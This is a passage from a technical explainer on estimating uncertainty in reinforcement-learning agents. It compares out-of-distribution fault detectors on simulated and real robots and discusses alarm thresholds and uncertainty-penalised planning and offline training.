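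They also tested a *posterior network*, which estimates how densely the training data cover the region around a state and converts this into an amount of evidence, *n*. It then blends its prediction with a cautious default:

blended prediction = (*n*₀ × default + *n* × prediction) / (*n*₀ + *n*).

Suppose the default is 0, its weight *n*₀ is 1 and the prediction is 50. The result is 49.5 when the evidence *n* is 99, and about 0.5 when *n* is 0.01. The network's uncertainty also rises as *n* falls.

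These methods can fail if the network converts very different states into nearly the same features, because the distance between the states is mostly lost. *Spectral normalisation* limits this by keeping the features of distant inputs apart.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of value functions | Disagreement about future reward | Several networks, or one with several outputs | Errors the members share; dangers the reward leaves out |
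| Ensemble of dynamics models | Disagreement about the next state | Several networks, with many predictions per decision when planning | Errors the members share; changes that the inputs do not reveal |
| Single distributional network | Spread of possible returns | About the same as one ordinary network | The difference between chance and ignorance |
| Dropout | Spread of outputs when units switch off at random | One network, with many runs per decision | Unfamiliar states far from the data |
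| Distance-based network | Distance from the training data, or its density | Usually one run per decision | Changed physics in a familiar-looking state |

### Testing the estimates

Charpentier and colleagues propose four tests of whether epistemic and aleatoric estimates behave differently in reinforcement learning. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment and be higher in environments very different from that one. An agent that explores according to its epistemic uncertainty should also learn from fewer attempts, and cope better with a changed environment, than one that explores according to its aleatoric uncertainty.

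Researchers added each of four methods (dropout, an ensemble, deep kernel learning and a posterior network) to the same basic agent and trained each version on pole balancing and two other simulated control tasks. Where a method estimated both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, agents that explored by epistemic uncertainty learned much faster and coped better with disturbances than agents that explored by aleatoric uncertainty.

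The uncertainty estimates did less well. Only the posterior network's epistemic uncertainty fell during training, while the other methods' estimates rose or failed to settle. Dropout and the ensemble were also poor at detecting unfamiliar states, which the two distance-based methods detected well. But those states were pure random noise, which is far from any real reading and so suits methods that measure distance, and a subtler fault such as a sticky wheel would be a harder test.

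None of these tests shows whether an uncertainty estimate is correct, because nobody knows the true value. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by taking inputs from 13 real datasets and generating the outputs from known families of functions with known noise. They could then calculate the correct uncertainty and compare it with estimates from 17 methods on 312 tasks, all of which involved predicting numbers rather than controlling anything.

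The rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. For aleatoric uncertainty, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. The two best methods both used a Gaussian process.

Every method was better at tracking the spread of plausible answers than at tracking its own expected error, which also includes bias:

true epistemic uncertainty = (variance of the plausible answers) + (their average − the model's prediction)².

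Suppose the data make 8 and 12 equally plausible, so the average is 10 and the variance is 4. A model that predicts 16 is 6 away from that average, so its epistemic uncertainty is 4 + 6² = 40. An ensemble whose two members predict 14 and 18 also averages 16, but the variance of their predictions is only 4, which leaves out nine-tenths of the total.

The best method also depended on how the new data differed from the old. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether the models' epistemic uncertainty could pick out red ones. Methods that did well in the main comparison also did well here, because most red wines lay far from the training data. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from that data, the ensembles did best, and the two leading methods did little better than guessing.

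### The dispute over separating the two uncertainties

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use different formulas for the split. Take two networks whose quantiles are (2, 8) and (5, 5). The total variance is 4.5, but its division depends on the method:

| Method | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of means, average of variances | 0 | 4.5 |
| Clements and colleagues' split by quantile | 2.25 | 2.25 |
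| Clements and colleagues' estimate for two networks | 4.5 | 0 |

Clements and colleagues' two results differ because a sample of two is so small, and they would converge in a large ensemble. The top two rows would still differ because they use different definitions. The top row counts only disagreement about the average return, while the middle row also counts disagreement about the shape of the range.

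Experiments also support the critics. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared methods on image classification and found that the estimators that make most sense in theory performed poorly. Aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on standard tests, which suggested that they measured much the same thing. *Position* (2026) cites three studies in which aleatoric scores were better than epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

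Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, reply that a high correlation may be correct, because both uncertainties really are high in the same places if a model makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous inputs. Wizgall and colleagues' data support this reply. In their tasks, true aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.42 with the true spread of plausible answers, and they concluded that the two estimates mix less than earlier work had reported, at least by that measure. The correlation also depends on the network's design. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trained the two estimates on separate parameters and targets, which substantially reduced their correlation without hurting the predictions.

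A deeper objection is that the split depends on the model and its inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, not a property of the data. An extra sensor can make apparent randomness learnable, as the velocity readings did for the pole. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can do the same by tracking hidden factors that a simpler model treats as noise.

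*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proved that in some cases no amount of data from normal operation reduces epistemic uncertainty, but one observation of a different kind resolves it. For example, if the cart never uses its emergency brake in normal driving, a million hours of deliveries would not show whether the brake works, but a single test would. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) therefore recommends stating what could reduce the uncertainty, such as more data, another sensor or a better model, before calling it reducible.

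These objections do not make the estimates useless, but they do make it important to choose one for a particular decision. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, argues that the two uncertainties cannot be split exactly and that designers should start from the task. Paplhám and colleagues proved a related result for a model that may decline to answer. When there are limits on both its total error and its avoidable error, the best rule is to decline whenever

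(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic

exceeds a threshold, with λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ the rule depends on total uncertainty, and at λ = 1 it depends only on the epistemic part.

The theorem concerns predictions, but a controller faces a similar choice between total and epistemic uncertainty when deciding whether to use its fallback. Suppose a gusty situation has an aleatoric uncertainty of 9 and an epistemic uncertainty of 1, while an unfamiliar one has 2 and 6. The gusty situation has the higher total (10 against 8), but the unfamiliar one has more epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the better guide if the fallback is a full stop that avoids the gusts altogether. If the fallback is another controller that would face the same gusts, handing over helps only where the policy lacks knowledge, so epistemic uncertainty is more useful.

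### When the members agree and are wrong

Disagreement among ensemble members cannot reveal an error that they all make. Members that start out identical and learn from the same data never disagree, and even members that differ can make the same mistake because they share a design. Larger networks may make this problem worse. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes "epistemic collapse", in which measured epistemic uncertainty vanishes as networks grow.

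Carrasco-Davis and colleagues add a term for the distance between the ensemble's average and the learning target:

average squared error = (target − average prediction)² + epistemic + aleatoric.

If the target is 20, the two members that both predicted (0, 10) still have a disagreement of 0, but the distance term is (20 − 5)² = 225, which reveals their error. The total is 225 + 0 + 25 = 250.

The researchers use this term to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from again, not to raise alarms. An alarm could use it only after the outcome is known, and a single outcome also depends on chance. If the return is equally likely to be 0 or 10, every outcome is 5 away from the average, so the distance term is 25 even when the members are exactly right. Engineers would need to average over many similar outcomes to tell a wrong model from bad luck.

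### Why a large estimate is not a probability of harm

Epistemic variance has units of squared reward, so it is not a probability of an accident or of anything else. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise a variance of 25 to 2,500 without making anything more dangerous. Even a perfect estimate of what the agent does not know would not measure how bad the possible outcomes are.

Calibration can help in part. *Conformal prediction* uses past cases to widen a model's predicted ranges until they contain the true value a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this guarantee requires new cases to be statistically interchangeable with past ones, which unfamiliar conditions are not. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 1% of situations are unfamiliar and the ranges are always wrong there, they can still be right 90% of the time overall by being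 right in about 90.9% of the other situations.

A more direct approach is to compare the uncertainty estimate with measured performance. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) does this for a simulated power grid, using an ensemble of distributional networks with dropout. The method runs the trained policy and a reference policy from states that were not in the training data, and collects the states in which the trained policy does measurably worse. It then sets the limit on epistemic uncertainty so that no more than a chosen share of those states, say 5%, fall below it. When uncertainty exceeds the limit, a conventional optimiser takes control. This gives the limit a practical meaning, but the method needs a good reference policy and enough examples of poor performance. The chosen share also may not hold for kinds of failure missing from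 those examples.

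## How to set an alarm for unfamiliar conditions and test it

An uncertainty estimate makes a machine safer only if something acts on it. A *detector* is a program that scores how unusual the current situation is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score may measure how much the models in an ensemble disagree, how far the situation is from the training data, or how much a dynamics model's prediction differs from what happened next. Engineers have to choose the threshold, then measure how many faults the alarm catches, how often it goes off when there is no fault, and how long it takes to go off after a fault begins.

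### From a score to an alarm

Engineers fit the detector on one set of normal runs and choose the alarm threshold on a second set. The second set has to be separate because a detector usually gives low scores to the runs it learned from, so a threshold based on those runs would be too low and would cause false alarms in service. Engineers then test the detector on further normal runs and on runs with deliberate faults.

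The threshold normally comes from normal runs alone, since nobody has recordings of faults that nobody foresaw. One simple rule is to note the highest score in each of *n* normal runs and use the highest of those as the threshold. If the next normal run is statistically interchangeable with the others, each of the *n* + 1 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so

chance of a false alarm in the next normal run = 1/(*n* + 1).

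*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task, which gives a false-alarm limit of 5%. A limit of 0.5% would take 199 runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves a general form of this guarantee, which covers false alarms at any point in a successful run.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that engineers might have collected. If none of their 19 runs falls in the top tenth of scores, the true rate is above 10%. The chance of that is 0.9^19, or about 14%.

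The rule is a form of conformal prediction. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that changing surroundings, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift can undermine its guarantee. A warehouse cart with worn wheels may trigger more false alarms than it did when new. Recalibrating the detector would reduce them, but would also make it treat worn wheels as normal.

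A limit on false alarms needs a unit of time. A 5% rate per run may be acceptable, but 5% per decision would give the cart a false alarm every two seconds. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three ways to state the limit: the average time between false alarms, the chance of one within a set period, and the chance of one ever. These are not interchangeable. For example, if false alarms come at a constant rate, averaging one every eight hours, the chance of at least one in an eight-hour shift is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%.

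### What each measure leaves out

Detection rate, false alarm rate and delay can each mislead on their own, because a detector that is always on catches every fault immediately and one that never goes off has no false alarms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore ranks detectors by speed only if they flag at least 40% of failed runs and no more than 60% of successful runs.

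AUROC, the chance that a detector scores an abnormal case above a normal one, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. But a machine has to operate with one threshold, and AUROC does not measure whether the alarm comes in time.

Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a goal, then made the box bigger, made it 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the table's edge or set it moving. They counted it as an accident if the arm dropped the object on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. Three detectors had average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90 for telling altered runs from normal ones.

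The researchers then set each threshold so that 99% of normal scores fell below it. To find the last moment at which an alarm could have helped, they replayed every accident, freezing the arm earlier and earlier until the accident no longer happened. That moment came on average 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change. The detectors went off by then in only 52% to 65% of cases. Their false alarm rates were 81% to 85%, apparently because the count included runs in which the box was unfamiliar but the arm caused no accident.

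Part of the shortfall arose because freezing the arm could have prevented only 151 of the 198 accidents, while the published rates match shares of all 198. Even a perfect alarm would have averaged about 84%. With the moving box, a perfect alarm could have scored 40%, and the detectors scored 18% to 32% despite AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98.

### Eight detectors and nine faults on a simulated lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew compared detectors on a wider range of faults. They used one trained policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight readings and four possible actions (firing one of three engines, or none). They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs. For each of nine faults, they then made 20 runs of up to 500 steps, with the fault starting at step 166.

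| Detector | What it scores | Mean AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model (PEDM) | Error in the predicted next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Averages, spreads and trends in recent readings | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density estimate | How rare the state was in normal runs | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between several models' predictions | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
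| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the readings from a compressed version | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average normal state, scaled by normal variation | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar states drift apart | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Small deviations, added up over time | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) is an ensemble whose members each sample several plausible next states. Its score is the squared distance from the real next state to the nearest of these samples, so it is high only when all of them are far from the real next state. Ensemble disagreement, by contrast, does not take the real next state into account, which may be why it ranked lower here, as it did on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

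Results varied more between faults than between the leading detectors. This table shows the results of the detector with the highest AUROC on each fault.

| Fault | Best AUROC | Best detector | Its false alarm rate at 95% detection | Its mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in every reading | 0.999 | Time-series features | 0% | 0 |
| Readings that drop to zero at random | 0.998 | Time-series features | 0% | 1 |
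| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | Time-series features | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | Density estimate | Under 1% | 0 |
| Engine command that sticks | 0.919 | Density estimate | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement becomes larger | 0.927 | PEDM | 17% | 297 |
| Movements grow larger over 200 steps | 0.869 | PEDM | 49% | 326 |
| Readings that arrive late | 0.697 | PEDM | 85% | 323 |
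| Movements grow only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | PEDM | 88% | 334 |

The four faults that were easiest to detect all corrupt the readings. The researchers added them to the recordings after the flight, so the policy never reacted to a false reading. Late readings are harder to detect because each one is a normal state from a few steps earlier. The fault tied to the main engine starts and stops depending on the policy's actions, and no detector did much better than guessing at detecting it.

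PEDM had the best average AUROC but the worst average delay, at 272 steps. Only 334 steps remained after the fault began, and a run without an alarm counted as a delay of 334. PEDM's average delay for the main-engine fault was 334 steps because it never went off in any of the 20 runs. PEDM was slow because of its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score it gave to any held-out normal step. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of normal scores, so the delays reflect different tolerances for false alarms as well as different detectors.

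Choosing a detector by AUROC alone or by delay alone can lead to a poor choice. For the fault that made every movement larger, PEDM had a slightly higher AUROC than time-series features (0.927 against 0.899) but took 297 steps to raise the alarm instead of 27. For the main-engine fault, the cumulative sum was the fastest detector, but its AUROC of 0.470 was worse than guessing.

PEDM is also less accurate when the fault is weaker. Its 17% false alarm rate applies to movements 2.2 times as large as normal. When movements were only 15% larger than normal, its AUROC fell to 0.608, and catching 95% of abnormal moments would have meant false alarms in 70% of normal ones.

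### Comparing scores at the same timestep

A detector's score can rise during a run even when nothing is wrong. For example, a lander firing its engines and touching down is harder to predict than one descending steadily. If researchers compare scores from before and after a fault, they are also comparing early moments with late ones, so a detector whose score simply rises over time will seem to detect the fault.

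Mittag and colleagues control for changes in the score over the course of a run by pairing each faulty run with a normal run that has the same random seed, then comparing the two scores at step 300. This control lowered the AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539 and that of PEDM from 0.935 to 0.874. On runs with no fault, Lyapunov divergence separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812, which explains most of its apparent success.

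The control makes the comparison fairer, but all these figures still come from one policy on one simulated task, with sudden faults that started at a fixed time. Mittag and colleagues present the ranking as a worked example of their test framework, not as a general judgment of the detectors. They could rank differently on a robot that sees through a camera.

### Why most alarms can be false

PEDM's result on the larger movements, 95% detection with 17% false alarms, sounds usable. Whether it is depends on how often anything abnormal happens. Suppose 1 moment in 1,000 is abnormal. Among 100,000 moments,

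- 100 are abnormal, and the detector catches 95 of them
- 99,900 are normal, and the detector raises a false alarm in 17% of them, or 16,983.

Only about 1 in 180 alarms is real, or 95 out of 95 + 16,983. An operator would soon stop checking them. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,050 normal moments. The warehouse cart has a stricter requirement. It may stop needlessly at most once in a shift of 288,000 decisions, so its false alarm rate can be no higher than about 1 in 288,000.

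A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Another option is to keep the threshold and act only after several alarms in a row. If a fault persists and each moment's alarm is independent of the last, requiring *k* alarms in a row reduces the false alarm rate from 0.17 to 0.17^*k* and the detection rate from 0.95 to 0.95^*k*. For a cart making ten decisions a second at a speed of 2 metres per second, the results are:

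| Alarms required in a row | Share of alarms that are real | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting a fault | Distance travelled in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 metres |
| 3 | 15% | 24 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.7 metres |
| 5 | 85% | 14 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 1.2 metres |
| 7 | 99% | 8.2 hours | 0.9 seconds | 1.7 metres |

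Requiring seven in a row just meets the limit of one false alarm per shift. But the cart then travels 1.7 metres before it begins to respond and needs another 1.4 metres to stop on a dry floor. This total of 3.1 metres is too far if a person is standing 2 metres away.

The table is also too optimistic, because false alarms come in clusters in practice. A bump in the floor, for example, may look unusual for half a second. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur at 0.17 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 11% of normal moments instead of 0.5%, and only about 1 confirmed alarm in 128 is real. Engineers therefore need to measure the effect of a waiting rule on long recordings of normal operation.

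Averaging recent scores works in a similar way. In the six simulated tasks of *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, averaging over 20 steps instead of using each score alone raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for medium-strength faults, but it also raised the average delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2.

### DEEDEE: two numbers per sensor

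Newer detectors try to improve on this trade-off in different ways. DEEDEE, which Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, introduced in October 2025, aims to be simple and fast. An earlier detector, DEXTER, calculates 794 statistics for each sensor reading over a short window of time. DEEDEE calculates two over the last ten steps. One is the average, and the other measures how similar the latest value is to the rest:

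similarity = *s* × exp(−*d*/σ²),

where *d* is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the earlier ones, and *s* and σ are settings.

For example, in a window of four steps with *s* = 1.5 and σ² = 16, readings of 0, 0, 0, 0 have an average of 0 and a similarity of 1.5. If the sensor starts to swing between −2 and 2, the average is still 0, but *d* is 32 and the similarity falls to 0.2. If the readings move to a steady 3, the similarity stays at 1.5, but the average rises to 3. For each sensor, a set of random decision trees called an *isolation forest* then scores how easily this pair of average and similarity can be separated from normal pairs. DEEDEE averages the scores over all sensors.

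Training DEEDEE took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. When noise correlated over time was added to a pole-balancing agent's readings, DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.96, while PEDM's was between 0.51 and 0.62.

PEDM beat DEEDEE in one of the 12 tests with noisy readings, although the text accompanying the published results reports that DEEDEE won all 12. In that test, on a simulated arm called Reacher, PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. PEDM also scored higher in five of ten separate tests on the same arm. When a strong force pushed the arm, for example, PEDM scored 0.98 and DEEDEE 0.65. A detector that uses only the readings cannot check whether they follow from the agent's action.

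Aljaafari and colleagues compared moments after the fault with moments before it in the same run, so drift in the scores may have affected their figures. For detection, they reported only AUROC, so an engineer would have to set an alarm threshold and measure the detection delay before using DEEDEE as an alarm.

### RAPT: a monitor on a real humanoid robot

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, February 2026) starts from a strict limit on false alarms. Its monitor checks a Unitree G1 humanoid robot 50 times a second. A neural network with a memory of recent readings learns normal movement in simulation. For most tasks, it compresses the robot's readings and rebuilds them, giving a mean and a variance for each. A reading far from its mean scores high, and higher still if its variance is small.

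RAPT raises an alarm if any one reading scores more than 5 standard deviations above its highest score in calibration, or if the average score over all readings passes a similar limit with a margin of 3 standard deviations. Checking readings separately matters on a robot with many joints because an average can hide one abnormal reading. If one of 100 scores rises from 1 to 31 and the rest stay at 1, the average rises only to 1.3. In simulation, using the highest individual score instead of the average improved detection by 14.3%. Engineers can also use the individual scores to see which joint to inspect. An optional check raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range.

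RAPT and four rivals were tested on four simulated tasks with 15 kinds of fault, with false alarms allowed in 0.5% of normal episodes. RAPT caught 72% of faulty episodes, and the best rival caught 38%. Their AUROCs were closer, at 0.92 and 0.77, so comparing AUROC alone would hide how much better RAPT performed at a threshold strict enough to use.

On the real robot, RAPT was calibrated on three normal runs of one minute each. It caught 56 of 63 faults with the range check and 54 without it. The faults included pushes, collisions, extra weight and motor failures. RAPT raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs, during a ten-minute run that was meant to be difficult.

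This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but 15 normal runs are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. One false alarm in 15 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 32%. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 0.5% would take about 600 normal runs without a false alarm. The tests also covered only one robot over a short period, so they could not show how well the alarm would work after months of wear.

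### The irreversibility test

In November 2026 the team behind OOD-RL-Bench published a detector that uses two dynamics models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action. The other works backwards, recovering the previous state from the next one. At each step the detector calculates

contrast = log(likelihood of the next state) − log(likelihood of the previous state, working backwards).

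It then measures how many standard deviations the contrast is from its normal value at that point in a run. If the contrast at step 300 is normally 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a contrast of 4 scores 4. These scores are averaged over the last 20 steps. The contrast was meant to cancel out the difficulty of transitions that are hard to predict in both directions, so that only abnormal transitions would stand out.

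The researchers compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task. They set the strength of the faults before running any detector so they could not favour one. The new detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. At 95% detection, its false alarm rate was 13%, compared with 22% for PEDM. With thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of normal steps, the new detector took 11.1 steps to go off and PEDM took 12.5, a difference that could be due to chance. PEDM's long delays on the lunar lander had come largely from its strict threshold.

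Testing a version with only the forward model showed that the backward model was unnecessary. The simpler version had about the same AUROC and went off 2.2 steps sooner. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends it and credits the good results to smoothing, taking the agent's action into account, and comparing each score with the normal value for that timestep.

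The 0.958 is not directly comparable with PEDM's 0.874 in the July benchmark, because the main comparison included only the four faults that the researchers could control in all six tasks. These were noise, dropout, sudden shifts and stuck actuators, which had all been among the easier ones on the lunar lander. In a separate test of the lander fault that made every movement larger, the new detector scored 0.805 and PEDM 0.790. For late readings, the new detector reached only about 0.68.

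Comparing scores by timestep also assumes that all runs follow a similar course. That is true of a lander that always starts high and comes down. For a warehouse cart that drives all day, step 300 doesn't mark any particular stage, so its engineers would have to compare each score with scores from similar moments on other trips, such as turning a corner with a full load.

### Choosing a detector for the faults a system will meet

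No detector performed best on every fault in these tests, so the choice of detector should start from the faults. Haider and colleagues recommend first defining the operating domain, then identifying how unfamiliar conditions could arise in it, and only then choosing a detector, a threshold and a fallback. For the cart, the second step might produce this table.

| Likely fault | How it shows up | What to use |
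|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens or noisy sensor | The pattern of readings over time | Time-series features, or DEEDEE if computing power is scarce |
| Wet floor or sticking wheel | The cart's response to a command | Prediction error from a dynamics model |
| Cart in a part of the building it never trained in | An unfamiliar state | Density or distance from the training data |
| Late sensor readings | Hardly at all in the readings themselves | Time stamps on every reading |
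| Weak emergency brake | Only when the cart brakes hard | A brake test at the start of each shift |

The last two rows don't need a learned detector. Late readings and faults tied to one action were the hardest to detect on the lunar lander, and direct measurements or scheduled tests find them more reliably.

The engineers can then choose and test the alarm in six steps:

1. Find the last useful moment for each fault. Replay simulated accidents with the fallback starting earlier and earlier, and record how much warning it needs.
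2. Set one limit on false alarms for the whole system, per shift or per run, and divide it among the detectors. Two detectors that each raise a false alarm in 0.5% of runs may together do so in 1%. In RAPT's simulations, adding the range check reduced detection from 75% to 72% at the same overall limit.
3. Set each threshold on normal runs that the detector did not learn from, including the difficult ones, such as full loads and crowded aisles.
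4. Inject each fault at several strengths, including mild ones, and compare each run with a normal twin. At the chosen threshold, record the share of faults caught before the last useful moment, the false alarms and the delay.
5. Keep at least one kind of fault out of the process until the choice is final. A detector chosen for its results on ten known faults may do worse on the eleventh.
6. Estimate how often each fault will occur in service and calculate what share of alarms will be real. If nearly all will be false, add a waiting rule and repeat step 4, because the extra delay may push the alarm past the last useful moment.

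If no detector passes, the engineers can slow the cart to give the alarm more time. At 1 metre per second instead of 2, the cart travels half as far while the system waits for seven alarms in a row.

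## How to make the agent choose cautiously

An agent that plans ahead can estimate how uncertain each plan is before carrying it out and prefer one that stays in familiar conditions. This lets it act earlier than an alarm, which goes off only once something unusual has begun. This caution usually reduces reward, so the designer has to decide how much to give up.

### Subtracting uncertainty from a plan's score

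Radic Webster and Flach changed how the planner described earlier scores each candidate sequence of actions:

score = predicted reward − β × uncertainty,

where β is a number the designer chooses. With β at 0, the planner ignores uncertainty. To calculate the uncertainty of a sequence, the planner does the following:

1. It makes 12 copies of the current state and assigns each copy at random to one of four separately trained dynamics models.
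2. Each model predicts what happens to its copies over the ten steps of the sequence. A copy keeps the same model throughout, so that differences between the models can build up.
3. At each step, the planner measures the variance of the 12 predictions for each reading, then divides it by the usual variance that many steps ahead.
4. It averages the results over all readings and steps.

Step 3 includes the division because predictions always spread out as they reach further into the future. Without it, the last few time steps would dominate the average. An uncertainty of 1 means that the predictions vary as much as usual, and 4 means four times as much.

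Suppose plan A has a predicted reward of 100 and an uncertainty of 4, while plan B has a reward of 90 and an uncertainty of 1. Plan A scores higher when 100 − 4β is greater than 90 − β, which is true when β is below 10/3. Above that, the agent chooses plan B. A third option, plan C, is to stand still, with a reward of 60 and no uncertainty. It scores higher than plan B when β is above 30.

| β | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
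|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 60 | A |
| 2 | 92 | 88 | 60 | A |
| 5 | 80 | 85 | 60 | B |
| 40 | −60 | 50 | 60 | C |

β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of uncertainty. If an engineer multiplies all the rewards by ten, they must also multiply β by ten, or the agent will become less cautious.

The penalty only affects how plans rank against each other. If plans A and B both had an uncertainty of 40, the agent would choose plan A whatever the value of β, because the penalties would be equal. An agent in wholly unfamiliar conditions would therefore still act, so it also needs an alarm and a fallback.

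Averaging can also hide one very uncertain step. A ten-step plan with an uncertainty of 1 at nine steps and 21 at the other has an average uncertainty of 3, so it looks safer than a plan with an uncertainty of 4 at every step. Where a single wrong step can be irreversible, a designer might penalise the highest uncertainty instead of the average.

This measure also does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. Each model predicts a range of next states, so even copies that share a model can end up in different places. Randomness in the environment, such as gusty wind, therefore raises the score too. Radic Webster and Flach acknowledge this and suggest it may be useful where chance itself makes control unsafe.

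### The cart-and-pole experiment

To test the planner, Radic Webster and Flach trained the four models on records of random pushes, after removing leans of more than 6 degrees to one side. They then froze the models so the agent could not learn about the missing angles during the test. When they started the pole at the edge of the deleted region, successive rounds of planning shifted the candidate plans towards the familiar side. The cautious agent spent less time in that region than the ordinary planner and earned less reward, but these results do not show that it fell less often. Its results also varied less from run to run.

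Nobody told the agent which angles to avoid, so the experiment shows that disagreement between models can steer a planner away from a gap in its data. But each result is an average over only three random seeds. If the penalty had no effect, the cautious planner would still do better in all three runs one time in eight. The gap was also unusually easy to find, because it had a sharp edge in a system with only four readings.

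This idea has since become common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, includes a short program that scores plans, with one penalty for uncertainty and another for known safety costs. *K-PWM* (2026) adds a similar uncertainty penalty to a planner that has to estimate the full state from incomplete readings.

### Penalties when learning from fixed records

A designer can also apply the penalty during training. This suits offline learning, where the agent cannot test its guesses. Two methods from 2020 set the pattern. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train an ensemble of dynamics models on the records and use it to simulate short runs. They then train a policy on the simulated runs, with each reward reduced:

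penalised reward = reward − λ × uncertainty.

Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's penalised return in the learned model is never higher than its true return, provided that the uncertainty term is at least as large as the model's real error. A policy that does well despite the penalty should therefore do well in reality. But the guarantee can require a very large penalty. If rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, one version of the theory sets λ, the weight on the uncertainty term, at 99. Suppose a model gives two outcomes probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5% when both are really 50%. Its error by the theory's measure is 0.01, so the penalty is 0.99, which cancels almost all of the maximum reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate the error from their models' predicted variance. This estimate may be too low, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the working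 system.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It labels each combination of state and action as known or unknown. In training, any unknown combination sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step.

MOPO and MOReL can lead to different choices. Suppose a warehouse cart has a ten-step shortcut that earns 10 per step but crosses unfamiliar floor for two steps, each with an uncertainty of 3. A familiar route earns 80 in total. Under MOPO with λ at 2, the shortcut is worth 100 − 2 × 2 × 3 = 88, so the cart takes it. Under MOReL, if 3 is above the cut-off, the shortcut ends in HALT and the cart takes the familiar route. Yu and colleagues consider it an advantage that a MOPO policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground. The cut-off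 is easier to defend where one bad step can kill someone.

Both methods performed well on the benchmarks of the time. Kidambi and colleagues had the best results in 12 of 20 settings, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method. However, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when its records include expert decisions. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that methods of this type can fail even with a perfect dynamics model. The simulated runs are short, so the agent reaches some states only at the end of a run. It uses its estimate of their value but never tries an action from them, so nothing corrects an estimate that is too high. A penalty on model error cannot fix this, because the overestimate does not come from model error. *Long-Horizon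 Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces the penalty with a Bayesian approach.

A policy trained this way also has no uncertainty estimate while running, unless engineers add one. It has learned to stay near the recorded conditions, but without an estimate it cannot become more careful when the floor gets wet.

### Too little caution and too much on a walking robot

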